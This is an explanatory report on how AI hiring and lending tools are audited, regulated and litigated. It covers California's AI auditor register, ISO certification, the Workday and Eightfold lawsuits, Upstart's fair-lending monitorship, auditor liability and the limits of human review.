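California has gone furthest towards regulating AI auditors in the United States. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, which his office calls the first of their kind in the country. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Assembly Bill 1405 requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company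 needs to comply with state law. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems.

The register could make it easier to identify auditors and hold them to common rules, but being listed doesn't show that an auditor can find discrimination. It's also unclear how many hiring audits the register will cover, because California's civil rights rules encourage employers to test for bias but don't require an outside audit.

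OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they could add to a patchwork of conflicting rules while national and international standards were still developing.

The main international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI, including who is responsible, how to assess risks and how to review the results. Organisations can pay an outside body to certify that they follow it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for these certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors.

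These standards could improve how companies run their own checks. But certification under ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, not the results of a particular product. A developer could have good procedures for assessing and recording risks and still sell a résumé screener with an impact ratio of 0.6. The organisation also normally chooses and pays its certifier.

Individuals can also earn certificates. In 2025, ISACA, an association for IT auditors, introduced a certificate in AI auditing for people who already have an audit qualification. The multiple-choice exam covers governance, the operation of AI systems and auditing techniques. BABL AI, one of the busiest auditors under New York's law, sells its own training, which includes the statistics used in bias testing.

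A candidate can learn useful things from such courses, but none of the main schemes seems to require auditors to show they can find discrimination in a real or realistic system. An auditor could know the four-fifths rule and still not notice that an employer's data is missing most of its rejected applicants.

A practical exam could test an auditor's competence. Examiners could give each candidate hiring records from ten invented companies, about half of which discriminate. In one set of records, gaps in two jobs would cancel out when the jobs were pooled. In another, the hiring tool would look fair only because its scores were random. Including fair companies would prevent candidates from passing by accusing every company. Someone who guessed would have about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right.

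Practice and feedback probably also help. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent.

### Would licensing shut out the best critics?

Any requirement for auditors makes it harder to become one. Large accounting and consulting firms can easily pay for exams, insurance and registration, while a university team or a small newsroom may not be able to. A law that allowed only licensed auditors to examine algorithms might have stopped *Gender Shades* and ProPublica's work on COMPAS. These investigations found some of the most important disparities, but the people who did them had no auditor's licence and the companies had not hired them.

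Licensing doesn't always improve quality. *Outsider Oversight* reports that several studies found that changes to states' licensing requirements had no meaningful effect on the quality of accountants, and that stricter rules for dentists didn't improve patients' results. The evidence on teachers is mixed. Licensing also tends to reduce the number of people offering a service, which would be a particular problem if governments suddenly required thousands of AI audits.

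Detailed standards can also encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement, as the reviews of DNA software showed. However, *Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which Belgian financial auditors made fewer errors and became more independent after their standards moved towards clearer rules.

The best reply to this objection is to limit the requirement to legally mandated audits. An employer that needs such an audit would have to use a certified auditor, but anyone could still test the software and publish the results. California's law seems to work roughly this way, since it bars unregistered people only from covered audits. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly committee's analysis, also defined an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. Under that definition, a journalist investigating a company for her own newspaper would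 probably not have counted as an auditor.

This doesn't fully protect independent researchers. If companies had to share their records only with certified auditors, everyone else could still publish but would have much less evidence to work with. A company could also dismiss an unwelcome study because its authors weren't on the register. The proposal in *Outsider Oversight* to certify journalists and campaign groups would help with both problems if they could afford certification and the exam tested their ability to find discrimination rather than their experience at an accounting firm.

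## Who must act when an audit finds a disparity?

Suppose an auditor tells an employer that its résumé screener passes Black applicants at 70% of the rate for white applicants. In most of the United States, no auditing law requires the employer to publish that figure or change the software. The employer may be breaking discrimination law if it keeps using the screener, but someone has to bring a case to establish that. The table shows the steps from the audit report to a remedy.

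| What has to happen | Why it may not | Where the law helps |
|---|---|---|
| The public sees the finding | The company can usually keep an audit it commissioned private | New York City makes employers post a summary |
| Someone decides that the gap is too large | New York sets no pass mark, and neither does the EU's AI Act | US agencies have used the four-fifths rule, which the EEOC plans to withdraw |
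| The company repairs or drops the software | Audit laws rarely require it | The AI Act will make developers correct systems that break its rules |
| Rejected applicants learn that they may have a claim | An audit describes groups, and nobody has to contact the people in them | From 2027, Colorado employers must explain the software's role in a rejection |
| Someone takes the company to court | Applicants lack the records and may miss the deadline | Some regulators can sue on their behalf |

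To sue under Title VII, a rejected applicant normally has to complain to the EEOC within 180 days of the rejection, or 300 days in states with their own enforcement agency. New York requires only one audit a year, so someone whom the software rejects in January may not see an audit that shows a disparity until the following January, too late for a Title VII claim over that rejection.

Few applicants have sued so far. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, cites experts who say this is because many applicants don't know when an employer uses AI and because lawsuits over new technology are complicated.

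### Mobley v. Workday: vendor or employer?

Mobley sued Workday, not the employers that turned him down. He says he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Another rejection was for a job at Hewlett Packard that, he says, had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there.

Workday replied that US employment discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it is neither. In her July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday is not an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that Workday can be liable as its customers' agent if they hand it their traditional job of rejecting applicants.

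Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40. The employer is discriminating, but the maker of the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's software does play a part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

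Lin also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew about the screening. It seemed to Lin that if the vendor couldn't be liable as an agent, nobody would be. Her ruling doesn't release employers, who remain responsible for hiring decisions they delegate.

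Mobley argued that Workday had intended to discriminate because it knew about its tools' effects. Lin dismissed that claim because knowing that a practice harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. By the same reasoning, an employer that learns of a disparity from an audit and does nothing has not necessarily committed disparate treatment, so an applicant who sued would usually have to rely on disparate impact.

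At this stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, so Lin has not found that Workday discriminated, or even that it acts as an agent in practice.

### Fifteen thousand applicants

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, if three things are true:

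- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application;
- the result was not a recommendation to hire;
- the employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period. Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. Members can seek an order to stop the practice without showing that they would have been hired, because having to compete on unequal terms is a sufficient injury. They may have to show more to receive damages.

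Two months later, Lin also let applicants join the case if Workday had screened them with HiredScore, a product it acquired after Mobley sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025).

In March 2026, Lin held that the federal age discrimination statute lets job applicants, not just employees, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). Their decisions don't bind Lin, but a higher court could side with them and end the age claim.

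On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed. Workday had argued that the state's law doesn't protect people elsewhere who apply for jobs outside California. Lin held that it can, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. This could help applicants in states with weaker laws, at least against Californian vendors. Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the correct procedure to add it.

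Workday told Reuters that the claims are false, that its software looks only at qualifications, and that it tests its products rigorously to make sure they don't harm protected groups.

### Workday's attempt to split up the group

By September 2026, the plaintiffs were also seeking to represent much larger groups of applicants in a class action (Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)). Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the existing age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both of Workday's filings.

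Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It says two companies built the three disputed features, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Recruiters then decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it, and declined to say what caused the rejections.

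These are one side's arguments, but the missing ages are a serious problem. Without them, nobody can compare selection rates for older and younger applicants, which is the first step of a disparate impact claim. In 2025, when the parties were looking for people to notify, Lin suggested that graduation years could substitute for ages. An expert could try the same, though errors in the estimated ages would make any gap harder to measure.

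Workday also makes a less convincing argument from the plaintiffs' statements. They describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Statements from people who were mostly rejected can't show how selection rates differed between the two groups of employers. With complete records, comparing the groups could be a good test. Suppose older applicants' impact ratio was 0.9 at employers that left the features off and 0.7 at those that used them. If the employers and applicants were otherwise similar, the software would be a likely cause of the difference.

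If Lin breaks up the group, each member would have to sue alone. A $300,000 statistical analysis costs $20 each when split among 15,000 people, but hardly any rejected applicant could pay for it alone. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

The case shows how the split between vendor and employer can protect both. Workday says its customers make the decisions. A customer can say it relied on a reputable product, and it may not know how the product treats other employers' applicants. Applicants must get records from both to test either claim.

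### Kistler v. Eightfold: a right to see the score

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, which ranks job candidates for large employers, on grounds that don't require proof of discrimination. They allege that the company collects information from online sources such as social media profiles and uses it in "hidden" reports that applicants can't correct (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). According to the law-firm bulletin *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, each applicant gets a "likelihood of success" score from 0 to 5.

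Their main claim is under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers credit files and background checks. If a court decides that Eightfold's scores are "consumer reports", an employer would have to tell applicants that it may obtain a report and get their written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer would have to give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant could then dispute mistakes, which the reporting company would normally have 30 days to investigate.

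In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it is a software company, not a consumer reporting agency, and that its customers use its product internally to analyse information that applicants provide (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). The strength of this argument depends largely on where the information comes from. It looks fairly strong if Eightfold only compares a submitted résumé with a job description, but if the company builds profiles from outside sources and sells the results, it looks more like a background-check company.

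In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that algorithmic scores of workers can be consumer reports, a view close to the plaintiffs'. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but a court can still reach the same conclusion from the statute.

A win would deal with one of the gaps in the table, because applicants would learn that software had scored them and what information it had used. It would do less about discrimination. A woman who sees a score of 2 can correct a wrong job title, but she can't tell whether men with similar careers scored 4. A model can also treat a group unfairly based on accurate information, such as a career break. Applicants might discover a pattern if thousands of them pooled their scores, which would resemble the crowdsourced audits that Sandvig and colleagues favoured.

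### Upstart: a disagreement over accuracy

Sometimes a company cooperates with an audit and still rejects the remedy. Upstart runs an online platform whose model helps banks approve and price consumer loans, based partly on borrowers' education. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The agreement let the monitor choose the tests after consulting the parties (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

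The results appear in Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) and two earlier reports. The monitor compared approval rates for each group and looked for a better model whenever a gap was statistically significant and the impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than four-fifths. Black applicants' ratio was below 0.90 in 2021 and again in early 2022. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, and in the 2022 results Hispanic applicants had a lower rate than white applicants, but both ratios were above 0.90. No gap in interest rates was large enough to count as a disparity. The monitor found no evidence that any single input was acting as a substitute for race or sex.

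The monitor then searched for a less discriminatory alternative by adjusting the model's settings and trying different combinations of inputs. It found one that would probably have reduced the disparity for Black applicants while remaining accurate enough. But Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished, so the alternative was out of date. The monitor recommended that Upstart run the same kind of search on its current and future models.

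Upstart accepted nearly all of the recommendations, according to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). It adopted the 0.90 threshold as the trigger for a search for alternatives. But Upstart and Relman Colfax could not agree on how accurate an alternative must be before Upstart should use it.

Suppose the existing model scores 80.0 for accuracy and the alternative scores 79.4. Each score has a standard error of 0.5, because a different sample of borrowers would give a slightly different result.

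- The monitor's method asks whether the alternative falls within the likely range of the existing model. That range is 80.0 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or about 79.0 to 81.0, so the alternative is acceptable.
- Upstart's method looks directly at the difference between the two models, which is 0.6. Both models are tested on the same borrowers and tend to make the same mistakes, so this difference is much more certain than either score.

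The standard error of a difference is:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the errors in the two scores. If r is 0.98, the standard error is √(0.25 + 0.25 − 0.49), or 0.1. The true difference is very likely between 0.4 and 0.8, so the alternative really is less accurate.

Both calculations are correct, but Upstart's shows whether any accuracy has been lost, while the monitor wanted to know whether the loss is large enough to matter in practice. The monitor noted that some lenders tolerate a 5% drop in performance before they rebuild a model, and such a lender would struggle to argue that a smaller drop makes a fairer model unusable.

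Upstart replied that, unlike an ordinary bank, it depends on money from lenders and investors who care a great deal about accurate predictions of default and early repayment. The monitor's tests partly supported this argument. The alternative model predicted default alone almost as well as the existing one, but estimates of its effect on the business were mixed.

The monitor's method also has a weakness. If its range reflected only the size of the test sample, four times as much data would halve the standard error and narrow the range to about 79.5 to 80.5. The alternative would then fail, although it would be no worse for anyone. A lender could avoid this by deciding in advance how much money it is willing to lose for a given reduction in the disparity, but the parties would still have to agree on the amount.

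Upstart's standard would cause a bigger problem in practice because almost any alternative model will score slightly worse on the chosen measure of accuracy, which Upstart's engineers had built the existing model to maximize. The monitor warned that companies applying such a standard may rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, however carefully they test.

Nobody had the power to settle the matter. The monitor could only make recommendations, and it accepted that a court might agree with Upstart. Protect Borrowers' *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) acknowledges that the monitor's work ended in March 2024 without a resolution. Because of the cost, Upstart also planned to use its newest technique for reducing disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80. If the ratio for Black applicants were 0.85, Upstart would use older methods to search for a model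 with a smaller disparity, and would adopt one only if it passed Upstart's accuracy test.

### Who answers for a bad audit?

If an auditor carelessly passes a tool that discriminates, the employer that paid for the audit can sue for breach of contract, but it may be happy with the result. The rejected applicants have no contract with the auditor.

Financial auditors have long had some protection from claims by outsiders. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender who had relied on a false balance sheet could not sue the accountants for negligence but could sue them for fraud. The court feared that one careless mistake could make an accountant liable to an unlimited number of people. California's Supreme Court later let outsiders sue over negligent statements, but only if the auditor had meant to influence them.

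A job applicant would have a harder case than the lender, who read the balance sheet and lost money by trusting it. Most applicants never see an audit. New York City's published summaries are partly for applicants, so an applicant there could argue that the auditor expected her to rely on one. She would still have to show that she relied on it and was harmed as a result. No US court appears to have decided such a claim against an AI auditor.

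Legislators can create a wider duty. Since 1933, US investors have been able to sue accountants who certified false figures in the documents for a new share issue, unless the accountants can show that they investigated properly. Regulators can also act. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

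European courts faced a similar question after a French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, had certified the company's quality system. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that European law on medical devices did not itself make the certifier liable to patients, and left the matter to national law. French courts later held TÜV liable, while German courts rejected similar claims. People harmed by a badly certified AI system could face the same differences between countries, though some systems may have no outside certifier.

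The case for auditors owing a duty to the public is strongest where a law makes people depend on the audit. Unlimited liability might drive out small auditors and independent researchers, who can't easily get insurance, so a legislature could cap damages and require proof of serious carelessness.

### Does a clean report protect the employer?

Good audit results are not a complete defence to a US discrimination claim. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). The state used a written test to decide who could be considered for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that this overall result was a defence to the claim. The Court held that the law protects individuals, and the test had shut some of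 them out. An employer with a good average impact ratio is in much the same position if one of its screening tools is discriminatory.

A good audit can still be useful evidence. Under California's rules, the quality, scope and recency of an employer's testing matter, as does its response to the results. An employer that found a ratio of 0.7 and changed its software should be better off than one that found the same ratio and did nothing. This gives companies a reason to test but does not protect those that test badly.

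Regulators have occasionally offered companies stronger protection. In 2020, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave Upstart a "no-action letter", in which a regulator says it does not intend to take action over a product. In return, Upstart had to test its model for adverse impact, share the results and research fairer alternatives. In 2022, Upstart asked to end the arrangement so it could change its model without waiting for the CFPB's review.

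Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. An employer can't answer a rejected applicant by saying that the software made the choice. The law probably confirms existing principles more than it changes them, because Lin had already said that employers can't escape federal liability by delegating their hiring. Evidence that an employer tested the software for bias can still count, as Cunningham and Witt note.

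### Can a human reviewer fix the problem?

Workday's defence depends partly on recruiters making the final decisions. Colorado's new law lets people who receive an unfavourable decision ask for human review. These safeguards work only if the recruiters and reviewers are willing to disagree with the software.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment at the University of Washington with 528 people. Participants chose candidates to interview for 16 occupations, using résumés whose names and affiliations suggested the candidate's race. Some also saw recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an AI that showed no racial preference, participants chose equally qualified white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased recommendations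 even when they considered them poor or unimportant.

The participants were in an online study and had no real vacancy to fill. Experienced recruiters who have to work with the people they hire might be more careful. But recruiters also have less time for each application, and the participants had chosen evenly without the software's influence.

A human reviewer who only occasionally decides independently of the software does little to reduce a disparity. Suppose the software passes 60% of group A and 40% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.67. The reviewer accepts its decision in 90% of cases and ignores it in the other 10%, where they pass half of each group. The final pass rates are 59% and 41%, which raises the ratio only to 0.69.

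Employers could ask reviewers to judge each application before they see the software's score, and give them the time and authority to overrule the software. Even then, a reviewer who sees one application at a time can't tell whether the software is rejecting too many people from one group. Someone else has to count the decisions for each group, including how often reviewers overrule the software, and be able to change the cut-off score or withdraw the software.
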